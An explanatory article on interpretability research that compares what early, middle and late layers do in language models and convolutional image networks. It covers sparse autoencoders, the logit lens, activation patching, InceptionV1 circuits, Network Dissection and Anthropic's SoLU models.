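# What early, middle and late layers do: neurons and sparse autoencoder features in language models, compared with image networks

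## What a layer, a neuron and a feature are, and how their roles are measured

A deep neural network computes its output in stages called layers, each working on the result of the one before. Nobody assigns the layers their tasks. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the output is good, so researchers have to find out afterwards how the work is divided. In the 2010s they found that networks that classify images detect edges in layers near the input and whole objects in layers near the output. In *Softmax Linear Units*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) described a similar order in language models, where early units assemble words and late ones break them up again for output. Do units at different depths of a language model do different kinds of work, and if so, is the pattern the same as in image networks?

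### One word's way through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and many words take several tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B splits "Colosseum" into four, according to *PatchLens* (2026). The example used here, from the Anthropic report, is "stragglers", which is split into three tokens, "st|rag|glers". None of the three relates to people who have fallen behind, and "rag" on its own means a piece of cloth.

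The model first looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, and gets a vector for it. In the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 that the blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, takes apart, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each vector has 1,600 numbers. "Stragglers" thus starts as three vectors at three positions. From here on each position keeps one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write this as

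$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what the layer computes from it. At any depth, then, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively removes it, by adding its negative.

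A transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. For example, at "glers" it can fetch what the stream holds at "st" and "rag". The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately and can turn the combined information into, for example, a direction in the stream that represents the whole word. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a final function turns these into probabilities for the next token.

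The vector at the position of "st" therefore starts out representing "st" and must end up as a prediction of the next token. To write "stragglers", for example, a model produces "st", then "rag", then "glers", and the Anthropic report describes a neuron in the last layer that fires on "st" and raises the score of "rag". The unembedding is not simply the embedding in reverse, because it is used to predict the next token rather than recover the current one. Elhage and colleagues explain that with no layers in between, the two matrices could at best predict which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Some models, including GPT-2, nevertheless use the same matrix for both jobs, which is called "tied" embeddings.

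In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, neurons are small filters that slide over the picture and compute the same thing at every location. A filter in the first layer covers a patch a few pixels wide. Each unit in the next layer combines several of these patches, and only units in much later layers cover enough of the picture to respond to a whole dog. Transformers don't have this limit, because attention in the first layer can already reach any earlier token. Image classifiers also end in a label, while language models have to return to the vocabulary they started from. So the order in which features appear across layers could come partly from the growing patch size alone in image networks, and partly from the return to tokens in language models.

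### Neurons and features

Inside the MLP, a first matrix maps the stream to a longer list of numbers, a nonlinear function transforms each number on that list, and a second matrix maps the result back. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. A single MLP typically has four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. In an ordinary model, leaving out constant terms, neuron $j$ has the activation

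$$a_j = \sigma(w^{\text{in}}_j \cdot h)$$

and adds $a_j\,w^{\text{out}}_j$ to the stream. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, keep the word "neuron" for coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way, by applying a nonlinear function to them. The channels of a convolutional network qualify too. A coordinate of the residual stream does not: one could rotate the entire space, adjust the matrices around it, and the model would behave exactly as before. It makes sense to ask what neuron 17 responds to, but not what coordinate 17 of the stream does.

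"Feature" is harder to define, as *Toy Models* describes. Defining a feature as any function of the input is too broad, because "cat" and "car" seem like features while "cat plus car" seems like a mixture of two. Counting only concepts that people understand is too narrow, because a protein-folding network may detect a chemical structure that nobody has named. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. In practice, most researchers treat a feature as a direction in activation space. The further a vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

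A single neuron often doesn't correspond to a single feature. The Anthropic report describes a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and Elhage and colleagues found the problem especially severe in language models. They favour the superposition hypothesis, that the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$.

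*Toy Models* demonstrates the effect in a small network with five features to store in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions causes interference, meaning that one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. Interference stays low when features are rarely active, because they are seldom active at the same time.

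Superposition complicates any comparison of layers by their neurons, because a survey of neurons finds only the features that line up with a single neuron. If superposition is heavier at one depth than at another, the survey will find different features at the two depths even where the layers have similar roles.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get the overlapping features back out. Researchers record the activation vector $x$ at one place in the model for a very large number of tokens, then train a small separate network to copy those vectors by way of a much longer list of candidate features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the two steps as

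$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_i$$

The encoder computes how active feature $i$ is. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features are simply off. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of feature directions. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|W^{\text{dec}}_i\|$$

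averaged over the data. The left-hand term is the copying error and the right-hand term grows with the total activity of the features. The constant $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them: raise it and fewer features are active on each token, but the copy gets worse. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a common variant that drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest activations.

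Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Around 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

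The copy can leave out information that matters a great deal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature dictionary. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A list of a layer's SAE features is therefore incomplete. It also depends on dictionary size, because a broad feature in a small dictionary tends to split into several narrow ones in a large dictionary. A count of "abstract" features could change for that reason alone.

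Enthusiasm for SAEs has fallen somewhat since 2024. In two large evaluations that Peng and colleagues review, SAEs were worse than simple methods such as logistic regression at detecting a concept chosen beforehand. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are mainly useful for finding concepts nobody thought to list. Finding out what a layer contains is mostly a task of that kind, so the negative results matter less here than elsewhere.

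### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest way to guess a unit's job is to run the model over a lot of text and collect the passages on which the unit fires most strongly. But people see themes in such collections too readily. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers have found plausible themes even for directions picked arbitrarily. In BERT, an older language model from Google, annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the passages came from. The Anthropic team later added a caveat to its own report that top examples show only how a neuron behaves when it fires strongly. Top examples also don't show what effect the neuron has when it fires. Judged by its top examples alone, the "st" neuron could be mistaken for a detector of the token "st", which would suggest an early-layer role. Only its effect on "rag" shows that it helps produce the model's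 output.

That effect is visible in the weights. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix gives one number per vocabulary token, namely how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's score. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, apply the idea to both ends of an SAE feature:

$$l_E^i = W_{\text{enc}}^{(\cdot,i)}\, W_E^{\top} \qquad\qquad l_U^i = \text{FinalNorm}\left(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}\right) W_U$$

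Here $W_E$ is the embedding, $W_U$ is the unembedding, and FinalNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before the unembedding. The left-hand formula scores input tokens by how much they tend to activate the feature, and the right-hand one scores output tokens by how much the feature promotes them. Both can be computed without running the model on any text. In a model with a single layer, the right-hand formula fully describes what a neuron does, apart from complications due to rescaling. In a deep model, it covers only the direct path to the output and leaves out what later layers do with the signal. The method therefore works best in layers near the input or output, which are closest to the vocabulary. A middle-layer feature that matches no tokens might be abstract, but Liu and Deng point out that it might equally be steering attention in the next layer.

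The logit lens applies the unembedding to the whole stream instead of a single unit. The model's actual output is the unembedding of $h_\ell$ plus everything the remaining layers add. Set those additions to zero and what remains is

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U$$

which is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer $\ell$. In *interpreting GPT* the model has to continue "an aut", where the text goes on to "autoregressive". Its best guess at an intermediate layer is "oreceptor", and only later does it settle on "oregressive". It had found a way to finish a word before it found the right word.

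The logit lens works well on GPT-2 but less well on many other models, partly because the same content can take a different form at different depths. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo, it was biased towards some tokens by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. Their tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. The logit lens detects only content that already resembles an output token, so an early layer may hold information even when the lens produces gibberish.

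The methods so far only observe the model, which in the terms of *PatchLens* reveals what it represents. Finding out what it uses requires changing its activations. Ablation sets an activation to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and measures how much worse the predictions get. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe a more selective method in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. For example, we can run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrite one activation, such as the output of a single MLP, with the saved version. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that MLP carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every layer shows how the effect varies with depth. But the method only detects information that differs between the two prompts. It can't show where the model carries the information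 that the answer should be a city, because that is the same in both runs.

The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer's depth. McGrath and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that deleting early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect on the output, while deleting very late layers had only direct effects, because little comes after them. Heavy damage from removing layer 2 may therefore mean only that everything later depends on it. Later components can also compensate for a deleted part, which makes it look less important than it was. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in *The Hydra Effect* at about 70% of the missing contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) calls ablation unreliable for this reason, though usually good enough to tell important components from unimportant ones. All the compensating components found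 so far are in late layers, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes this to the search method, which works less well further from the unembedding.

### Abstractness and relative depth

Someone who expects abstract concepts in the middle layers will probably find some when reading top examples from those layers, so the claim needs a measure that could show it to be wrong. Templeton and colleagues offer good candidates: whether a feature responds to the same idea in several languages, in images as well as text, or both in code with a security hole and in a discussion of security holes. Their scores from 0 to 3 rate how well a description fits the text on which a feature fires, not how abstract the feature is, so a feature for one particular word could get the top score. They deliberately chose features with simple interpretations for this scoring, since abstract ones are harder to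 score. A feature called "semantic" may not be abstract either. Liu and Deng use the word for features whose top tokens belong together, such as "http", "HTTP" and "https", which is close to the opposite of abstract.

Measuring a layer's role also requires comparing it with other layers. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries only at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because they expected to find abstract features there. They found many, but their results don't show whether the middle layer has more of them than other layers do.

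Researchers usually compare layers across models by their relative position, because layer 20 is near the end of a 24-layer model but in the first quarter of GPT-3, which has 96. For example, when Liu and Deng calibrate at two-thirds depth, they use layer 16 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 27 in Gemma 2 9B and layer 20 in Llama 3.1 8B. This convention assumes that each stage of processing takes up the same share of the layers in every model. A deeper model might instead use all its extra layers for one stage, in which case layers at two-thirds depth would do different work in different models.

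## Convolutional image networks: from edges to objects

Chris Olah spent years at OpenAI studying a single image network, InceptionV1, before he worked on the Anthropic report. Google researchers published InceptionV1 in 2014, and it sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a team to study one at a time. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report spending thousands of hours on individual neurons, so InceptionV1 is the main case here. It was already clear in 2013 that the layers of image networks progress roughly from detecting edges to detecting objects.

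### The first look at deeper layers

In the first layer of a convolutional network, a filter's weights apply directly to pixels, so they can be displayed as a small picture. These pictures nearly always show edges and blobs of colour. Deeper filters take in the outputs of other filters, so their weights don't form a meaningful picture.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, got around this by running the network backwards. They trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. To examine one activation, they set all others in that layer to zero and undid the network's operations one by one until they reached the pixels. This gave them an image of whatever had caused the activation. Pooling was hard to undo because it keeps only the largest value in each small region and discards its location, so they recorded the locations when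 running the network forward and put the values back in the same places when running it backwards. They did this for the nine strongest responses of randomly chosen units in layers 2 to 5.

Units in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 units responded to textures, such as mesh, and to printed text. Many layer 4 units were specific to certain classes, such as dog faces or birds' legs, and layer 5 units responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs in varying poses. A small shift or change of scale in a photograph changed the first layer's activations dramatically, but the top layer's much less.

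The nine photographs for one layer 5 unit seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass in the background. In another test, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a car. The most active layer 5 unit responded to text on the car, but the predicted class depended most on the wheel, so the most active unit doesn't necessarily determine the prediction.

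Zeiler and Fergus also found weak evidence that later layers keep less information about the parts of an object. They covered the same part of the face, such as the left eye, in five dog photographs and measured how consistently the activations changed, with lower scores meaning more consistent changes. At layer 5, the scores were 0.067 to 0.079 for an eye or the nose, and 0.107 for random parts of the dog. At layer 7, the scores were nearly the same, about 0.069 for the eyes and nose and 0.073 for random parts. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may be separating breeds, but they tested only five dogs.

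### InceptionV1 layer by layer

To picture what a neuron responds to, Olah's group instead started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the neuron fired as strongly as possible. They then compared the result with real photographs that activated the neuron to different degrees, and with the weights going in and out of it. They sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families. The later layers have no comparable inventory, only well-studied examples.

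| Layer | What the units respond to |
|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Edges at one angle and position (Gabor filters) and colour contrasts, together 85% of units |
| conv2d1 | Edges at one angle, whichever side is darker; colour contrasts |
| conv2d2 | Lines (about 25% of units), tiny curves, corners, simple textures |
| mixed3a | Curves, changes from fine to coarse detail (15 units), small circles and eyes, triangles, absence of colour |
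| mixed3b | Cleaner curves, spirals, object boundaries, fur, crude small heads |
| mixed4a | Three-dimensional shapes, such as the top of a cup seen at an angle |
| mixed4b to mixed4e | Animals facing one way, dog heads, cars |

The 85% figure comes from *Distill*, a summary of the inventory in the newsletter Dynamically Typed. The boundaries between rows are less sharp than they look in the table. Curve detectors, for example, exist in four consecutive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a, and many of those in mixed4a are better described as detectors of particular things with curved edges. Many mixed3b units fit no simple description because they respond to some animal part and to many other things. The researchers regarded some of their neuron families as real and others as merely convenient groupings, and they examined many neurons for only a few minutes each.

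Nobody had predicted the fifteen units in mixed3a that respond to changes in detail, which is evidence that researchers did not simply find the features they expected. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports that each unit fires when there is fine detail on one side and little on the other, as with a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background. In the next layer, mixed3b, these units mostly feed detectors for the boundaries of objects. Eight of the 20 mixed3b neurons that they influence most strongly help to detect boundaries.

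The same detectors appear about 29% of the way through AlexNet and ResNetV2-50, and about 33% of the way through InceptionV1 and InceptionV4. Relative depth therefore works well as a common scale for this family across networks of different sizes. But this is only one early feature in four convolutional networks, so it provides little evidence about later stages.

### How simple units combine into complex ones

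A neuron in a convolutional layer computes

$$a_j(p) = \text{ReLU}\Big(b_j + \sum_i \sum_{\delta} w_{ij}(\delta)\, a_i(p+\delta)\Big)$$

where $p$ is a position in the image, $i$ runs over the units of the previous layer, $\delta$ runs over the positions that the filter covers, and $b_j$ is a constant. With a 5×5 filter, unit $j$ has 25 weights for each earlier unit $i$. Laid out as a grid, they form a small map of where $i$ should be active for $j$ to fire.

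The maps are often easy to read. A neuron in mixed4c detects cars. Its weights from a wheel detector are positive at the bottom of the grid, and its weights from a window detector are positive at the top. It therefore responds more strongly to windows above wheels than to the same parts in the wrong order. For curve detectors in mixed3b, the positive weights from smaller curve detectors trace out the curve. Each point along the curve has to contain a short piece running in the right direction, and pieces that bend the opposite way reduce the detector's activation.

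Dog heads take more steps, and they matter a great deal to this network because ImageNet has around a hundred breeds of dog. *Zoom In* traces the circuit across four layers:

1. One set of neurons detects parts of a head facing left, and a mirrored set detects the same parts facing right.
2. Each set has negative weights to the other, so evidence for a left-facing head suppresses the right-facing units.
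3. Units for a head joined to a neck follow, which accept the head only on the correct side of the neck.
4. Finally, neurons with positive weights from both sets respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

A simplified version shows what the negative weights do. Let $l$ and $r$ be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. The two middle units compute $\text{ReLU}(l-r)$ and $\text{ReLU}(r-l)$, and the final unit adds them to get $|l-r|$. The result is large if the head clearly faces one way, and zero if the evidence for both directions is equal. A simpler network could have ignored direction from the start and fired on any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had found this solution instead. They also note that some connections bypass the two pathways, so evidence of a head also reaches the final units by other routes.

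Inferring an algorithm from a network's weights can go wrong, since researchers may notice the large weights that fit their explanation and ignore the rest. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their explanation by building curve detectors by hand, using the rules they thought they had found. The hand-built neurons responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did, across a range of sizes and angles, but handled colour and texture less well. This is strong evidence for their explanation of curve detection, but nobody has rebuilt the dog-head circuit in the same way.

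### Why complexity increases with depth

Part of the reason is the growing patch of image that each unit covers. If a unit covers $r$ pixels across and neighbouring units sit $s$ pixels apart, a filter of width $k$ on top of them covers

$$r' = r + (k-1)\,s$$

In Zeiler and Fergus's network, each first-layer filter covers a patch of the image 7 pixels wide, and successive patches start 2 pixels apart. Pooling over 3×3 neighbouring outputs widens the patch to 7 + 2×2 = 11 pixels. Pooling also moves in steps of two, so its outputs are 4 pixels apart in the image. A 5×5 filter in the next layer would cover 11 + 4×4 = 27 pixels of the image's 224-pixel width.

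But units become more complex even where the filter doesn't get wider. A Gabor filter in conv2d0 fires on an edge with the dark side on the left, say, and stays silent when the dark side is on the right. No single filter can respond to both, because swapping dark and light flips the sign of its weighted sum. The network therefore learns such filters in pairs with opposite weights, and a neuron in conv2d1 adds the two:

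$$\text{ReLU}(w \cdot x) + \text{ReLU}(-w \cdot x) = |w \cdot x|$$

This neuron responds to the edge either way round. Its filter covers a single position, so it can do this because of the second layer, not because it takes input from a larger area of the image.

In a convolutional network, deeper units cover larger patches of the image and also build on more layers of processing. These two changes happen together, so the order of features from edges to objects can't show how much each contributes. Image transformers separate them better, because the patch a unit covers doesn't have to grow with depth.

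### Counting concepts in each layer

Examples from each layer don't tell us how common such units are. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the examples with a fixed matching rule. They assembled a large set of images in which people had marked colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit $k$, they found the activation level that it exceeds only 0.5% of the time, and marked the image regions above that level. They then compared these regions, $M_k$, with the regions labelled as concept $c$, $L_c$, over the whole dataset:

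$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not which networks have more of them.

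They applied the rule to two copies of AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers, one trained to recognise objects and the other scenes. In both, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more detectors for objects and parts emerged in the fifth. MIT CSAIL, where the method originated, lists 110 of the 384 units in the third layer of such a network as matching 40 concepts. Most of the matches it displays are textures, such as "swirly" and "honeycombed", and a few are colours or objects.

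Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the units of the scene network. Raters saw 15 image patches per unit and decided whether a description fitted most of the patches.

| Layer | Units with a description that raters confirmed | Share of the layer | Automatic label also fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 54% |
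| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 71% |

The last column covers only units with a confirmed description. Its value is lowest for conv1 partly because the dataset has few labels for what that layer detects (47 textures and 11 colours, compared with 584 objects). The same bias affects the detector counts and exaggerates the contrast between early and late layers. The rule can also attach the wrong label. In InceptionV1's mixed3b, the best match for one unit is "cat", but the unit seems to detect whiskers pointing left. Mistaking a part for the whole animal makes a layer look more advanced than it is.

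Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons are meaningful units to study. They randomly rotated the activation space of AlexNet's fifth layer, which mixes all the neurons together without losing information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so concepts in this network line up with individual neurons far more often than with random directions.

The training task also affects which detectors a network develops. Networks that learned to recognise scenes had more detectors than those that learned to recognise objects. Versions of AlexNet trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors in the last layer but few object detectors. One that learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors. These networks have the same or nearly the same architecture,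 which suggests that a deep network develops object detectors only if its task requires them.

### Which layers depend on the task

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured this dependence without interpreting any units. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first $n$ layers of network A, froze them, and trained new layers on top to recognise the classes in B. If the combined network performs as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied layers must be useful beyond their original task.

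Yosinski and colleagues found that layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Performance fell slightly when they copied three layers, and more when they copied four to seven. It fell partly because later features are more specialised, and partly because neurons in neighbouring layers had adapted to one another during training. A control experiment revealed the second cause. The researchers froze the first $n$ layers of network B and retrained the rest on the same task. Performance still dropped for cuts after layers 3 to 6, most of all after 4 and 5, because the new upper layers couldn't learn to work with the frozen ones as well as the old ones had. This accounts for most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, and specialisation is the main cause only at layers 6 and 7.

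Without the control, the middle layers would have looked much more specific to their task than they were. The same problem affects any experiment that splits a network in two and attributes the resulting damage to what the layers represent.

Transfer also got worse when the two tasks had less in common, as when one half contained only man-made things and the other only natural ones. When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers keep learning instead of freezing them, the new network did slightly better than one trained on B alone, by 1.6 percentage points on average. Even late layers evidently contain much that is useful for other tasks. In a classifier, though, it is hard to distinguish the most abstract features from those closest to the output, because the output is itself a list of objects.

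### Features that no single neuron represents

The hierarchy described so far is made of individual neurons, but some of InceptionV1's neurons are polysemantic, such as one in mixed4e that responds to both cats and cars. *Zoom In* finds a clean car detector in mixed4c but no equally clean one in the next layer, where the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This is an example of superposition, and it shows how polysemantic neurons can arise. Someone who examined only individual neurons would wrongly conclude that the network stops representing cars after mixed4c.

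Sparse autoencoders let researchers look for features that they had missed when studying individual neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained them on the same five early layers that Olah's group had catalogued. One conv2d1 neuron that the group could not classify split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and edges. A mixed3b neuron for boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one.

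The curve detectors are the most instructive case because researchers had already studied them closely. *Zoom In* describes them as together covering all angles, but measurements with drawn curves show gaps where no neuron responds well. Gorton found SAE features that fill several of these gaps. She also used SAEs to split a neuron that responds to curves at two very different angles. This gave mainly two ordinary curve features, plus a leftover feature that still responded to both angles. When Gorton trained SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty, the leftover feature became weaker and the two ordinary ones stronger, which suggests that the leftover feature was an artifact of the SAE and not something the network uses.

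Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, continued into layers mixed4a to mixed4e, which each have parallel branches with filters of different sizes. The features Bozoukov examined in the 5×5 branch represent complex geometric shapes in mixed4a, animals in particular poses or positions in mixed4b, a mixture of these and more general animal features in mixed4c, and particular species in mixed4d and mixed4e. In one circuit, separate features for animals facing left and facing right both feed a feature for animal faces in the next layer, which then contributes to features for fluffy white fur and for dogs' legs. The first step resembles the dog-head circuit that Olah's group had found in neurons.

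SAEs have therefore changed the list of features in these layers but not their order. But both studies rely on selected examples, and Gorton calls hers a very early report. Neither study counts the features of each kind in a layer, so there is still no SAE equivalent of the Network Dissection results.

### Texture, shape and written words

Units described as object detectors may not detect whole objects. A unit that fires on dogs, for example, might respond only to fur. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether whole networks relied on shape or texture, using images that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always answered "cat", based on the shape, while standard networks trained on ImageNet mostly answered "elephant", based on the texture. The researchers then trained the same architecture on images repainted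 in the styles of various artworks, which scrambled the original textures. It relied much more on shape, which showed that the texture bias came largely from the training images.

This weakens the evidence from matching units to labels more than the evidence from circuits. Fur covers much of any photographed dog, so a fur detector can overlap with the label "dog" enough to be counted as a dog detector. But the car neuron requires windows above wheels, and left- and right-facing dog heads have the same texture, so a network that used only texture could not tell them apart. InceptionV1 clearly computes some shapes, but the results of Geirhos and colleagues are better evidence of how much its final answer depends on them.

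With different training, late layers can also respond to things more abstract than objects. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match images with their captions instead of sorting them into fixed classes. Goh and colleagues reported in 2021 that some neurons in the last layers of a convolutional version respond to an idea in almost any visual form. The best-known one fires on photographs of someone dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character, and an image of the word "spider". These neurons are the closest thing in a convolutional network to the abstract features that researchers look for in language models. They also led to mistakes. When Goh and colleagues stuck a label with the word "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

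## Anthropic's SoLU models: what early, middle and late neurons did

Olah's group could study InceptionV1 one neuron at a time because many of its neurons respond to a single recognisable thing. Language models were much harder to study this way because most of their MLP neurons seemed to respond to unrelated pieces of text. In 2021 Anthropic researchers worked out how very small transformers without MLPs function, but real language models have MLPs. Elhage and colleagues write that, despite significant effort, they had made very little progress in understanding the first MLP layer of any model.

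If superposition is the cause, researchers can either try to disentangle the features of a finished model or train a model that has less superposition. Elhage and colleagues expected the second to be easier, so they replaced the nonlinear function in the MLP with the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which makes neurons compete. Their account of early, middle and late neurons comes from exploring these modified models.

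### Making neurons compete

Many transformers use a nonlinear function called GeLU, which is close to

$$\text{GeLU}(x_i) \approx x_i \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7\,x_i)$$

The sigmoid is always between 0 and 1 and works like a gate. A large positive input passes almost unchanged, and a large negative one shrinks to nearly zero. Each neuron's gate depends only on that neuron's own input. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, so that each gate depends on every neuron in the layer:

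$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The gates in a layer always add up to 1, so one can open wider only if others close. In a layer with four neurons, an input of (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out nearly unchanged, at about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). When strong and weak inputs occur together, the weak ones almost vanish, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (1.9, 0, 1.9, 0).

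The first two inputs also differ in magnitude, so a fairer comparison is between (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2), which both have magnitude 4. SoLU reduces the first to a magnitude of 3.8 and the second to 1. A feature therefore keeps most of its magnitude if the model gives it its own neuron, but loses most of it if the model spreads it over several. This pushes training toward aligning features with neurons.

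The neurons in these models seemed much easier to interpret, but the models were worse at predicting text. They performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss, because a model that can't overlap its features can represent fewer of them.

### What the added LayerNorm undoes

Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm directly after the SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's numbers from each of them and divides the results by their standard deviation. They had hoped that this would keep activations at a reasonable scale and make training easier. It also reverses part of what SoLU does, as some more four-neuron examples show (they leave out LayerNorm's learned scaling):

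| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (4, 4, 0, 0) | (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (1, 1, 0, 4) | (0.04, 0.04, 0, 3.58) | (−0.57, −0.57, −0.60, 1.73) |

After SoLU, the second vector is more than five times as large as the first, but LayerNorm makes the two identical. So a weak feature spread over two neurons reaches the next step at full size, provided nothing else is active. In the last row, a strong fourth neuron is also active. The first two neurons now differ from the third by only 0.03, compared with 2 in the first row, and the weak feature is almost gone.

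The algebra leads to a slightly odd conclusion. The denominator of the softmax is a single number that all the neurons share, and LayerNorm ignores any such common factor. Therefore

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x \cdot e^{x})$$

and the rest of the model never notices the competition between neurons. A model trained with $x \cdot e^x$ instead of SoLU would behave identically. The steepness of the function does survive. An input of 4 comes out about 80 times as large as an input of 1, which is why the strong neuron in the last row drowns out the others.

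Elhage and colleagues suspect that this produces two tiers of features. Upper-tier features have their own neurons and dominate whenever they are active. Lower-tier features are spread over many neurons, and LayerNorm lets them through when no upper-tier feature is active. The researchers examined neurons before the LayerNorm, where lower-tier features are small and easy to overlook.

With the LayerNorm in place, the SoLU models performed about as well as ordinary ones. The team trained both kinds in sizes from 1 to 64 layers, or 10 million to 50 billion parameters. Each SoLU model predicted text about as well as an ordinary model within 5% of its size. On seven further tests, neither kind was consistently better, although SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

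### Rating 660 neurons

To test whether SoLU neurons were easier to interpret, Elhage and colleagues drew 60 random neurons from each of five SoLU models, with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, and 60 from each ordinary model of the same size. They drew another 60 from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU, for a total of 660. Three of the researchers rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, the rater skimmed about 20 passages on which it fired strongly and spent one to two minutes looking for a common theme. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest firings.

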